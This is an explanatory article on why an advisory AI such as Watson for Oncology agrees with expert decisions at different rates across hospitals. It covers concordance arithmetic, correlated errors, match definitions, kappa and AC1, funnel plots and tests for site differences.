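# Why an advisory AI agrees with experts more at some sites than at others

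## Why one AI can agree with experts at different rates

Watson for Oncology was an advisory AI, a system that recommends a decision but leaves a human expert to make it. IBM sold it to hospitals in the 2010s to help choose cancer treatments. Staff entered a patient's details, and the system sorted treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had trained it on their own treatment preferences, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

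Hospitals that compared Watson's recommendations with their own doctors' choices got very different results. In Bangalore, Watson matched the hospital's tumour board (the specialists who jointly decide a patient's treatment) in 96% of lung cancer cases, according to IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) reports that when oncologists in Copenhagen ran 31 virtual patients through the system, about a third of the recommendations matched Danish best practice, another third came close, and the rest were completely different. IBM and the Danish hospital both treated the rate as a measure of Watson's quality. IBM advertised the high figures as a reason to trust the product, and the hospital took its low figure as a reason not to buy it.

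Researchers still use the same measure for newer systems. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, 29 of which compared a language model's advice with a tumour board's actual decisions. For breast cancer alone, reported agreement ranged from 16% to 94%. Much of that spread comes from differences in models and prompting, but agreement can also vary widely when the AI is identical.

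### The terms

A site is any place, such as a hospital, court, field office, country or language market, where people use the AI and someone compares its advice with local decisions. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the AI's recommendation matches the local expert's decision, under a stated definition of a match. Medical papers usually call this concordance. An override is a disagreement in which the expert saw the AI's recommendation before deciding differently, so a study that compares the AI's output with decisions already on file can find many disagreements and no overrides.

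The reference standard is whatever an evaluator takes as the right answer, such as an outcome, a test result or a panel's verdict. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests. Under its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), developers may report a test's accuracy only if they compared it with a reference standard. If they compared it with anything else, they may report the result only as agreement, even though the arithmetic is the same. A local expert's everyday decision is usually not a reference standard.

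Case mix is the make-up of the cases a site handles, such as their severity or type. A threshold is the level of risk or suspicion at which an expert or an AI acts. Two careful doctors who read a scan the same way can still disagree about how worrying a shadow must be before they order a biopsy.

### What can make the rate differ

The simplest explanation is chance. The Bangalore lung cancer figure rests on 112 cases, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, and the Copenhagen figure on 31, where a single case moves the rate by three percentage points. With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap between 75% and 85%, but it could not plausibly produce one between 96% and a third.

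The sites may also have defined agreement differently. If the Copenhagen doctors had counted the "came close" recommendations as matches, their agreement rate would have roughly doubled without any change in Watson or the doctors.

Agreement rates can also differ because sites see different cases. Fierce Biotech reported that at a hospital in Bangkok, Watson agreed with the doctors on 91% of lung cancer cases and 76% of breast cancer cases. A hospital with the same doctors and software but a larger share of breast cancer patients would report a lower overall rate.

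Model failure means that the AI gives worse advice at a site, as judged by a reference standard rather than local opinion. A low agreement rate alone never establishes model failure, though it is the explanation most people think of first.

The remaining explanations concern the experts. Practice variation means that experts at different sites handle similar cases differently, which is legitimate when evidence, law, resources or the affected person's wishes justify it. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. In 36% of 190 invented colon cancer cases, Watson recommended a treatment that the Dutch guideline did not, compared with 0% for the American guideline. Evaluator bias is a systematic tilt in the experts' judgments that no such reason justifies, as when a clinic's doctors undertreat older patients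 out of habit. Finally, experts who see the AI's advice before they decide may follow it, which raises agreement whether the advice is good or bad.

Several of these causes can be present at the same site and cancel out. A hospital where the AI performs badly and doctors defer to it may report the same agreement rate as one where the AI performs well and doctors judge cases independently.

The list deliberately omits distribution shift, which is a difference between the data the AI was built on and the data at a site, either in the cases or in how the right answer depends on them. Distribution shift is a cause, whereas model failure is a result, and each can occur without the other. For example, a site with an unusually large share of easy cases has a shifted distribution but may get excellent advice. A faulty software update can ruin the advice at a site whose patients closely resemble those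 in the training data.

### The arithmetic of agreement

The simplest setting is a yes/no decision (treat or don't treat, detain or release) in which every case has a right answer. Let p be the prevalence, the share of cases where the right answer is yes. Sensitivity, s, is the share of those cases that a decision-maker gets right, and specificity, c, is the share of the other cases that the decision-maker gets right. The subscripts A and H refer to the AI and the human expert.

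Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth. In other words, once the right answer to a case is fixed, learning that the AI got it wrong does not change the odds that the expert did. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) offers advisers who did not communicate with each other as a situation where this may nearly hold. The two can then agree by both being right or by both being wrong, and the agreement rate is

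p[s_A·s_H + (1 − s_A)(1 − s_H)] + (1 − p)[c_A·c_H + (1 − c_A)(1 − c_H)]

The formula follows from one for pairs of imperfect medical tests in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014). The paper gives the probability of each combination of results, and adding the probabilities of yes-yes and no-no gives the agreement rate.

Suppose p is 0.3 at a site. The AI's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. The experts have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, so they miss more true cases than the AI but raise fewer false alarms. When the right answer is yes, the AI and the experts agree with probability 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66. When it is no, they agree with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.198 + 0.602, an agreement rate of 80%.

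If the two sets of values are swapped, so that the AI misses 30% of the true cases and the experts miss 10%, the agreement rate is still 80%. Each product in the formula multiplies one number for the AI by one for the expert, so the swap changes only the order of multiplication. Nobody can therefore tell from the rate alone which error rates belong to the AI and which to the experts.

A fuller table still doesn't show whether the AI or the experts are wrong. In the original example, the AI says yes and the expert says no in 14.75% of cases, and the reverse happens in 5.25%. The AI therefore recommends action more often than the experts, but this could be because the AI recommends it too often or because the experts miss things. Ling and colleagues point out that the table supplies only three independent numbers, while there are five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities).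 They address this by bringing in outside information on at least two of the unknowns, such as earlier studies of how often the experts are right.

The formula also shows how much the agreement rate can change when nobody's skill does. With the same AI and experts as in the example, agreement rises to 84% if prevalence is lowered to 0.1 and falls to 74% if it is raised to 0.6. Two sites whose agreement rates differ by ten points could therefore have equally good experts and the same AI, performing equally well at both.

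Perfect agreement is a poor target. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree in just over 90% of cases. At 72% accuracy, they agree in only 60%. By the same calculation, two equally accurate and independent advisers would each have to be right about 98% of the time to reach the 96% agreement seen in Bangalore. That seems unlikely in a field where specialists often disagree over treatment. The Bangalore figure seems more likely to reflect a generous definition of a match, or habits of practice that the Bangalore and New York doctors shared.

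### When the errors are correlated

It is convenient to assume that the AI and the experts make errors independently, but this is often false because some cases are hard for everybody. A language model trained on medical text may also pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors, a possibility that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) takes seriously. The paper cites a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In a small medical example from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all five AI systems missed the diagnosis in eight of 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who answered also missed it.

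The formula accounts for correlated errors with a covariance, which measures how much more often the AI and the experts err together than they would if their errors were independent. The covariance is cov_s for cases where the right answer is yes and cov_c for the rest. Every extra case in which both err is matched by an extra case in which both are right, so the agreement rate rises by 2[p·cov_s + (1 − p)·cov_c]. In the example, cov_s can be at most 0.07 and cov_c at most 0.045. At those maximums, agreement rises from 80% to 90.5%, although the AI and the experts are each wrong as often as before.

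| Situation, per 10,000 cases | Both right | Only the AI wrong | Only the experts wrong | Both wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 0.90/0.90, experts 0.70/0.95, independent errors | 7,875 | 875 | 1,125 | 125 | 80% |
| AI 0.70/0.95, experts 0.90/0.90, independent errors | 7,875 | 1,125 | 875 | 125 | 80% |
| AI 0.90/0.90, experts 0.70/0.95, greatest possible overlap | 8,400 | 350 | 600 | 650 | 90.5% |
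| A perfect AI, experts 0.70/0.95 | 8,750 | 0 | 1,250 | 0 | 87.5% |

The bottom two rows compare a perfect AI with one that is wrong in a tenth of all cases. The perfect AI agrees with these experts only when they are right, which is 87.5% of the time. The other AI agrees with them more often because it makes so many of the same mistakes, so a site that chose between the two by agreement rate would pick the worse one.

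Estimating how much the errors overlap requires a reference standard. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital record its clinicians' unaided judgments, run the AI on the same information, and score both. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 8%, only the AI errs in 6%, and both err in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, about half as many. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

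### High agreement, low agreement, good advice, bad advice

Tupasela and Di Nucci reached a similar conclusion without the algebra. They based their paper on interviews in Denmark and on published Watson studies, and their argument relies on four imagined scenarios.

Agreement between Watson and the oncologists can be equally high whether the advice is good or bad. If both pick the treatments with the best survival, Watson confirms what the doctors already knew. If both pick treatments with worse survival than the available alternatives, the doctors feel a false security and the developers conclude that the product works, which entrenches the mistake.

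When agreement is low, Watson's advice may be better than the doctors', and patients would benefit if the doctors followed it, or the doctors may be right and following Watson would harm patients. In both cases, the doctors see a recommendation that differs from their own, and the developers see a low agreement rate.

Tupasela and Di Nucci conclude that agreement is weak evidence of quality because it does not measure what happens to patients, and that evaluators should look instead at outcomes in population and cohort studies. They admit that their scenarios are contrived. A real site will have some cases of every kind, and many cancers may have no single best treatment. But the objection is especially strong for Watson, because its trainers taught it the New York doctors' preferences and did not train it on patient survival. A match in Bangalore therefore showed mainly that two groups of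 oncologists would have chosen the same treatment.

IBM argued in its defence that doctors have always sought second opinions, and that a matching opinion rightly boosts a doctor's confidence. This is partly right, but a second opinion is useful to the extent that it comes from someone who makes different mistakes. In the example with independent errors, the AI alone is right in 90% of cases, and where it agrees with the experts the shared answer is right in 98%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, that figure drops to 93%, barely better than the AI alone. The agreement rate does not measure how much their errors overlap.

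### Using disagreement to decide where to look

An agreement rate is more useful for finding cases to review than for grading the AI. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with one South Korean tumour board on 107 cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. On their first answers, the models matched the board in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases. All four differed from the board in 17 cases, none of which was among the 31 where surgeons judged the tumour anatomically impossible to remove. The odds of all four differing were about ten times higher where the board had recorded low confidence in its own decision. Only seven cases carried that label, so the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 69). Still, this disagreement was more common where the experts themselves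 were unsure, so the cases where it occurs are sensible ones to review first.

The same approach works between sites. Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer for oncology, told Fierce Biotech that there was value in at least one agreement study in every country that used Watson. That seems right as a way to find where local practice differs from the software's recommendations. But the reviewer needs to know how much each mismatch matters. Of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, only four systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones, so in most of the others a small change of dose could count the same as the wrong kind of treatment.

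The reviewer also needs to check files where the AI and the expert agree, because both can be wrong. In an FDA example with 220 patients, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 and disagree on nine. Both tests are wrong on seven of the 211. Rechecking only the nine disagreements would miss these errors, so the FDA wants at least a sample of the agreed cases checked against the reference standard as well.

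## Defining agreement so that sites can be compared

Two agreement rates are comparable only if the researchers counted the same things, and in published studies they often did not. They choose what counts as a match, which cases to leave out and whose decision to compare the AI with. Some of these choices change the rate by ten percentage points, and a few by thirty or more.

### What counts as a match

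Watson's three categories let a hospital count a match in two ways. A strict rule counts a match only if the doctors chose a recommended treatment. A loose rule also counts treatments from the middle category, "for consideration". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Watson matched the tumour boards in 1,299 of 2,463 cases (52.7%) under the strict rule and in 1,473 of 1,807 (81.5%) under the loose one.

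The totals differ because one South Korean study of 656 colon cancers is left out of the loose count. The data that Zhou and colleagues had combined its "for consideration" cases with the outright mismatches. The 81.5% looks like an error, since the paper's breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2%. For seven of the studies, both rules can be applied to the same 1,738 cases. The strict rule gives 55.2% and the loose rule 84.1%, a gap of 29 points with the same patients, doctors and software.

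The choice of rule can change how sites rank, because the loose rule raises some sites' rates more than others. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, list the results of 59 studies, including two of Watson and lung cancer in China. In the smaller one, with 149 patients, agreement was 42.3% under the strict rule and 65.8% under the loose rule. In the larger one, with 310 patients, it was 34.5% and 85.2%. The smaller study's rate is therefore about eight points higher than the larger study's under the strict rule, but about 19 points lower under the loose rule.

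Another problem with the loose rule is that a match is much easier to get if Watson lists ten treatments for consideration than if it lists two. The health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018) points this out in a *Journal Review* critique of one Watson study, and notes that the study did not give the number of treatments listed. Coiera suggests reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice typically appeared.

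Partial matches cause a similar problem with newer systems. Researchers at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad compared ChatGPT's answers with the tumour board's on 106 cases, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* The answers matched fully in 54.7% of cases and partially in 33%. The hospital could defensibly report an agreement rate of 55% by counting only full matches, 88% by including partial matches, or 71% by giving partial matches half credit, as the researchers' scoring did.

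The agreement rate also depends on how finely the researchers describe a decision. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 matched a Chinese hospital's pancreatic cancer board in 119 of 125 cases, or 95.2%. But a match only meant picking the same one of five broad categories of initial management, regardless of the choice, order or dose of drugs. The model and the board agreed on all 22 patients whose cancer had spread, which is unsurprising because few of the categories remain open at that stage. Liu and colleagues call 95.2% the upper bound that such a coarse measure supports.

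At the other extreme, *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* scores GPT-5.5 on eight separate decisions per patient, such as the type of breast surgery and whether to give radiotherapy. If an AI matched the doctors 95% of the time on each of eight decisions, and the mismatches were independent, the whole plan would match for only 66% of patients. Either level of detail can be reasonable, but every site has to use the same one, chosen before anyone sees the results.

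### Which cases stay in the count

The AI sometimes gives no advice. Watson did not support 110 of the 1,738 cases above, and Zhou and colleagues counted them as disagreements. Excluding these cases would raise the loose rate from 84.1% to 89.8%.

In the smaller Chinese lung cancer study, the researchers began with 182 patients and removed the 33 whose cases Watson did not support. Agreement among the remaining 149 was 65.8%, or 98 patients. Counting the 33 as disagreements would have lowered it to 53.8%. The higher figure is how often Watson's advice matches when it gives any, and the lower one is how often a doctor who consults Watson gets matching advice. Readers can calculate both if a site reports unsupported cases separately.

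Researchers also leave out cases with incomplete records. According to Wu and colleagues, this removed 16.6% of cases in a Dutch study of a system called Oncoguide. Liu and colleagues analysed only 125 of the 269 pancreatic cases that the board had discussed, and they had no record of why the other 144 were missing. ChatGPT agreed with the board on 95.2% of the 125. Across all 269 cases, the rate would be 44% if ChatGPT disagreed with the board on every missing case, and 98% if it agreed on every one. Neither extreme is plausible, but complicated patients are probably more likely to have incomplete files, so the published rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

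### Whose decision, and when

Draulis, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology*, found that Watson agreed with tumour boards in 90.7% of breast cancer cases but with individual clinicians in only 59.9%. They suggest that a board's combined expertise brings its decisions closer to the guidelines that Watson follows. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because two Indian studies supply most of the patients in the tumour board group, while a single Chinese study supplies 1,997 of the 2,899 in the other. The gap could just as well come from differences between the countries or the patients.

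A better test uses the same patients for both comparisons. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts reviewed 88 past cases without seeing Watson's advice. Under the loose rule, their choices matched Watson's in 87.9% of 223 readings. The treatments the patients had actually received matched in 80.7% of cases. Agreement was therefore about seven percentage points higher when measured against expert opinions than against treatment records. One plausible reason is that records also reflect what patients refused or could not afford.

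Sites must also report whether the experts saw the AI's advice before deciding.

The date of the decision also matters. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) covers 638 breast cancers from Manipal, the Bangalore hospital with the 96% lung cancer figure. The hospital's board had considered the cases between 2014 and 2016, and they were run through Watson in 2016. New treatments and guidelines had appeared in the meantime, so the board took a second, blinded look at every case where its original decision had not matched Watson's advice.

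Agreement with the original decisions was 73%. After the second look, it was 90% in results presented at a 2016 conference, as The Hospitalist reported, and 93% in the published paper. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* presented the rise as proof that Watson "has stayed up-to-speed with the science as it has evolved".

Coiera objected that the board had reconsidered only the disagreements. A second look could turn a disagreement into a match, but the board did not review the matches, so the agreement rate could not fall. The percentages imply that about 466 cases matched at first and 172 did not, and that about 128 of the 172 later became matches. If the board had also reviewed the 466 and decided against Watson's advice in a tenth of them, the final rate would have been about 86%.

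An inconsistent board would also produce a rise in agreement, even if medicine had not changed, because every mismatch gets another chance to become a match. Blinding does not prevent this, because the rise comes from which cases were sent back to the board.

The study therefore gives four agreement rates for the same patients. The strict figure of 62% comes from Wu and colleagues, and the figure of 46% comes from Coiera.

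| Manipal, 638 breast cancers | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Board's original decisions | 46% | 73% |
| After the board reviewed the disagreements again | 62% | 93% |

Coiera would use only the top row. That seems right, although the top row compares 2016 advice with decisions up to two years old. The hospital could have fixed this by sending every case back to the board, or by sending back all the disagreements mixed with a random sample of the matches.

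### Which software, and what people entered

A system's advice can become outdated while the system is still in use. Wu and colleagues report that in South Korea, Watson's agreement with doctors on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after insurance began to cover newer drugs, because Watson kept recommending the older ones.

Naming the version of a language model is not enough to make sites comparable, because the same version can give different answers to the same case. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, entered 242 gynaecological cancer cases into ChatGPT-5 three times on the same day, with the same wording. The core recommendations were the same all three times in only 90 cases (37.2%). If a site enters each case only once, its measured agreement therefore depends partly on chance.

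Agreement also depends on how the model is set up. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* tested GPT-5 on 100 gastrointestinal cancers in six set-ups, such as asking it to answer as a single specialist or to simulate a whole tumour board. Agreement with the real board ranged from 78% to 87%, and was highest when the researchers took a majority vote over several answers. Two hospitals testing GPT-5 could therefore differ by nine points because of the set-up alone.

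The AI's advice also depends on what someone typed in. At Manipal, two senior oncology fellows read the records and entered the details by hand, and Coiera notes that nobody tested whether the two would have entered the same case in the same way. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* attributes three of 12 mismatches to incomplete information in the referral. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on lung cancer was lower when doctors had no test result for a mutation in the EGFR gene, which helps determine the choice of drug. A hospital without access to that test could get a low agreement rate from an AI that performs well elsewhere.

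A site can easily check whether data entry affects the AI's advice by having two people independently enter the same few dozen cases. If the advice often changes with the person entering the case, the site has a data entry problem to fix before it looks at its doctors or its software.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Two decision-makers who both say no to almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither has looked at the cases. Several statistics try to correct for this. They all start from a table of four counts:

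| | Expert says yes | Expert says no |
|---|---|---|
| **AI says yes** | a | b |
| **AI says no** | c | d |

With n cases in total, the observed agreement is P_o = (a + d)/n. The most common correction, Cohen's kappa, compares this with P_e, the agreement to expect if the AI and the expert each kept their own share of yes answers but scattered them over the cases at random:

P_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)]/n²

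kappa = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Two sites with 100 cases each can both have 90% agreement and still have very different kappas. At site A the four counts (a, b, c, d) are 45, 5, 5 and 45. Half of the AI's answers and half of the experts' answers are yes, so P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. At site B the counts are 2, 5, 5 and 88. Only 7% of the AI's answers and 7% of the experts' answers are yes, so P_e is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87 and kappa is 0.03/0.13 = 0.23.

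When a label is rare, two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In an extreme example from *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators agreed 98.99% of the time on whether a rare label applied, but their kappa was nearly zero.

The prevalence-adjusted kappa avoids the paradox by setting P_e to 0.5 regardless of the data, which reduces the formula to 2P_o − 1. Both sites then score 0.80. For yes/no decisions, the result is only the agreement rate on a different scale, so it adds no information.

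Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If q is the average of the AI's and the expert's shares of yes answers, then

P_e = 2q(1 − q)

AC1 = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

At site A, q is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80. At site B, q is 0.07, so P_e is only 0.13 and AC1 is 0.77/0.87 = 0.89. Kappa and AC1 rank the two sites in opposite orders because, when one answer dominates, kappa counts nearly all agreement as expected, while AC1 counts very little.

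*Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), where the kappa paradox arose when annotators labelled user comments, recommends always reporting kappa with percentage agreement and a measure such as AC1. Reporting all three is better than reporting kappa alone, but AC1 can hide a real problem.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge whether individual criticisms in reviews of research papers were correct. Pairs of experts judged 568 criticisms by human reviewers and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. On 340 criticisms by AI reviewers, they agreed on 87.6%, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.84. The experts were about equally consistent on both sets by agreement rate or AC1, but not by kappa.

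If the two experts rejected criticisms about equally often, these figures imply that when one expert called a human reviewer's criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a fifth of the time. For AI reviewers' criticisms, the other agreed just over half the time. The overall agreement rate obscured this disagreement because most criticisms were correct and the experts usually agreed on those. The low kappa was a sign of the problem, but the counts are needed to see that the disagreement was over which criticisms were incorrect.

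Verbal labels for these statistics are best ignored when comparing sites, because different scales can give the same value different labels. A kappa of 0.5 is "moderate" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale but "substantial" on the scale in *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025).

### Reporting the whole table

Each site should publish its four counts. From them, anyone can calculate every statistic above and two simpler rates that are usually more informative: the share of the experts' yes decisions that the AI matched, a/(a + c), and the share of their no decisions that it matched, d/(b + d). The *HTT Test Report* from DIDSR, a research division of the FDA, uses this format. In its example, a reader agreed with an expert on 12 of the 13 cases that the expert had scored above a threshold, and on 11 of the 16 at or below it.

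Like the agreement rate itself, neither of these rates measures accuracy.

The table below adds two more invented sites, C and D, to the two above.

| Site | Counts (a, b, c, d) | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 | AI agrees when expert says yes | AI agrees when expert says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 2, 5, 5, 88 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 29% | 95% |
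| C | 45, 10, 0, 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 82% |
| D | 45, 0, 10, 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 82% | 100% |

At site B, the AI recommended action in only two of the seven cases where the experts acted. That would worry a hospital that bought the system to find such cases, though seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

Sites A, C and D look identical on the agreement rate, kappa and AC1, because these measures don't show the direction of disagreement. In all ten disagreements at C, the AI recommended treatment and the experts held back, while in all ten at D, the experts treated against the AI's advice. An investigator at C might ask whether patients there cannot afford the treatment or whether the AI recommends it too readily. At D, the investigator might ask whether the doctors overtreat or whether the AI overlooks something that they can see.

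If there are more than two options, the same approach works with a larger table that has one row and one column for each option.

For its agreement rate to be comparable with another site's, each site needs to report:

- the rule for a match, and the rate under both a strict and a loose version of it;
- how many cases it started with, how many it left out and why, and how many the AI could not advise on;
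- who made the decisions, and whether they had seen the AI's advice;
- the dates of the decisions and of the AI's advice, and which cases anyone reviewed again;
- the software version, the prompt and settings, and how many times each case was run;
- what information went in, who entered it, and whether a second person checked;
- the full table of counts.

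## Testing whether the differences exceed chance

Sites that count agreement in exactly the same way will still report different rates, because each has only a sample of the cases it might have seen. A few more difficult patients than usual can lower a hospital's rate in a year when neither the AI nor the doctors have changed. If a site's long-run agreement rate is p, the rate in a sample of n independent cases typically misses it by about one standard error:

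√[p(1 − p)/n]

With a long-run rate of 82.6%, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points for 40 cases, 2.7 for 200 and 1.7 for 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

League tables of raw rates are misleading because they don't account for sample size. Suppose that 20 sites all have a long-run agreement rate of 82.6%, and that ten report on 40 cases each and ten on 500. On average, the best and worst of the small sites would be about 18 points apart, and the best and worst of the large ones about five. Small sites would fill most of the top and bottom places in the table just because they are small. The nine Watson studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled also varied widely in size, from 30 to 656 patients, so at the same long-run rate the smallest would have a standard error nearly five times that of the largest.

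### An interval for each site

In an invented example, five sites use the same AI and the same rule for what counts as a match. Across all five, experts agree with the AI in 942 of 1,140 cases, a pooled rate of 82.6%.

| Site | Agreed | Rate | 95% interval | 95% funnel limits | 99.8% funnel limits | Distance from pooled rate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180/200 | 90.0% | 85–93% | 77.4–87.9% | 74.4–90.9% | +2.75 |
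| 2 | 165/200 | 82.5% | 77–87% | 77.4–87.9% | 74.4–90.9% | −0.05 |
| 3 | 150/200 | 75.0% | 69–80% | 77.4–87.9% | 74.4–90.9% | −2.85 |
| 4 | 27/40 | 67.5% | 52–80% | 70.9–94.4% | 64.1–100% | −2.53 |
| 5 | 420/500 | 84.0% | 81–87% | 79.3–85.9% | 77.4–87.9% | +0.81 |

The intervals in the fourth column use Wilson's method. With r for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the two ends are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

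The simpler textbook interval, r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For a site that agreed in 40 of 40 cases, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the site's true rate. Wilson's interval runs from 91% to 100%. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* (Barker, Migliavaca and colleagues, 2021) recommends either Wilson's interval or the more cautious Clopper–Pearson interval in such cases.

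The difference between two sites can be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for sites 1 and 5 overlap between 85% and 87%, but the gap between the sites is six points, with a 95% interval of about one to 11 points, which excludes zero. Checking for overlap, as people often do, is too strict because it allows for the estimate for site 1 being too low and the estimate for site 5 being too high, both by the full margin, which rarely happens.

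### The funnel plot

Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended a chart that takes size into account. The horizontal axis is the number of cases and the vertical axis is the rate. A horizontal line marks the pooled rate, and two pairs of curves mark how far a site of each size could plausibly stray from it by chance:

pooled rate ± z√[pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate)/n]

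The inner curves use z = 1.96 and should contain 95% of sites if all have the same long-run rate. The outer curves use z = 3.09 and should contain 99.8%. The curves get closer together as n grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

For the five sites, the inner curves are at about 71% and 94% for 40 cases, 77% and 88% for 200, and 79% and 86% for 500. Sites 2 and 5 lie between them, site 1 is above the upper curve, and sites 3 and 4 are below the lower one. All five sites lie within the outer curves, though site 3 is less than a percentage point above the lower one.

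A ranking would have put site 4 last and drawn the most attention to it. In the funnel plot, site 3 stands out slightly more, because agreement on 75% of 200 cases is stronger evidence of a real difference than agreement on 67.5% of 40 cases.

With so few sites, the pooled rate is a weak benchmark. Site 5 supplies 44% of the cases, so it pulls the pooled rate towards its own and looks less unusual than it otherwise might.

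### Testing the sites together

A chi-square test checks whether one shared agreement rate could explain all five results. At a shared rate of 82.6%, site 1 would have about 165.3 agreements and 34.7 disagreements, but it had 180 and 20. For each of the ten counts, the analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The results add up to 22.7. If the sites differed only by chance, this sum would average 4, the number of sites minus one (the degrees of freedom), and a sum of at least 22.7 would occur about once in 7,000 tries (p ≈ 0.0001).

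The sites therefore clearly differ as a group, although none of them crosses the 99.8% limits. Both results can hold because the chi-square test combines the evidence from all five sites, while the funnel plot shows each site separately. Three of the five sites fall outside the 95% limits, but if all five had the same rate, only one site in 20 would do so on average.

The test treats every case as independent, which is a serious problem when one doctor decides many of them. It also doesn't show whether agreement differs because the sites handle different kinds of cases. Checking that requires adjusting for case mix.

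### Testing many sites one by one

An organisation that checks hundreds of sites against 95% limits will flag some ordinary ones. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) plotted changes in infection rates at 168 NHS trusts, the bodies that run England's public hospitals. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, and about 8.4 would have done so by chance alone, so about half of the flagged trusts could have been false alarms. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also estimated that between a third and a half of the hospitals that HealthGrades, an American rating company, identified as unusually good or bad were false positives.

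The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With five sites, each needs a p-value below 1%. Sites 3 (0.4%) and 1 (0.6%) meet this threshold, but site 4 (1.2%) does not. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, warn that this correction may be too conservative when there are many sites, because it makes real outliers hard to detect. They suggest controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged sites that are false alarms. The usual procedure compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the second smallest with 2%, the third with 3% and so on. It finds the largest p-value below its threshold, then flags that site and every site with a smaller p-value. Here it flags sites 1, 3 and 4.

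The choice of criterion should depend on what happens to a flagged site. The false discovery rate is sensible if someone will only read 20 of the site's files, but the 99.8% limits are safer if its name will appear in a newspaper.

### Why I² does not measure the size of the differences

Studies that pool results from several places usually report I², which is

I² = (Q − degrees of freedom)/Q

where Q is a chi-square statistic for differences between the sites. Here it is (22.7 − 4)/22.7, or 82%. Roughly speaking, 82% of the variation in the observed rates is more than sampling error would produce.

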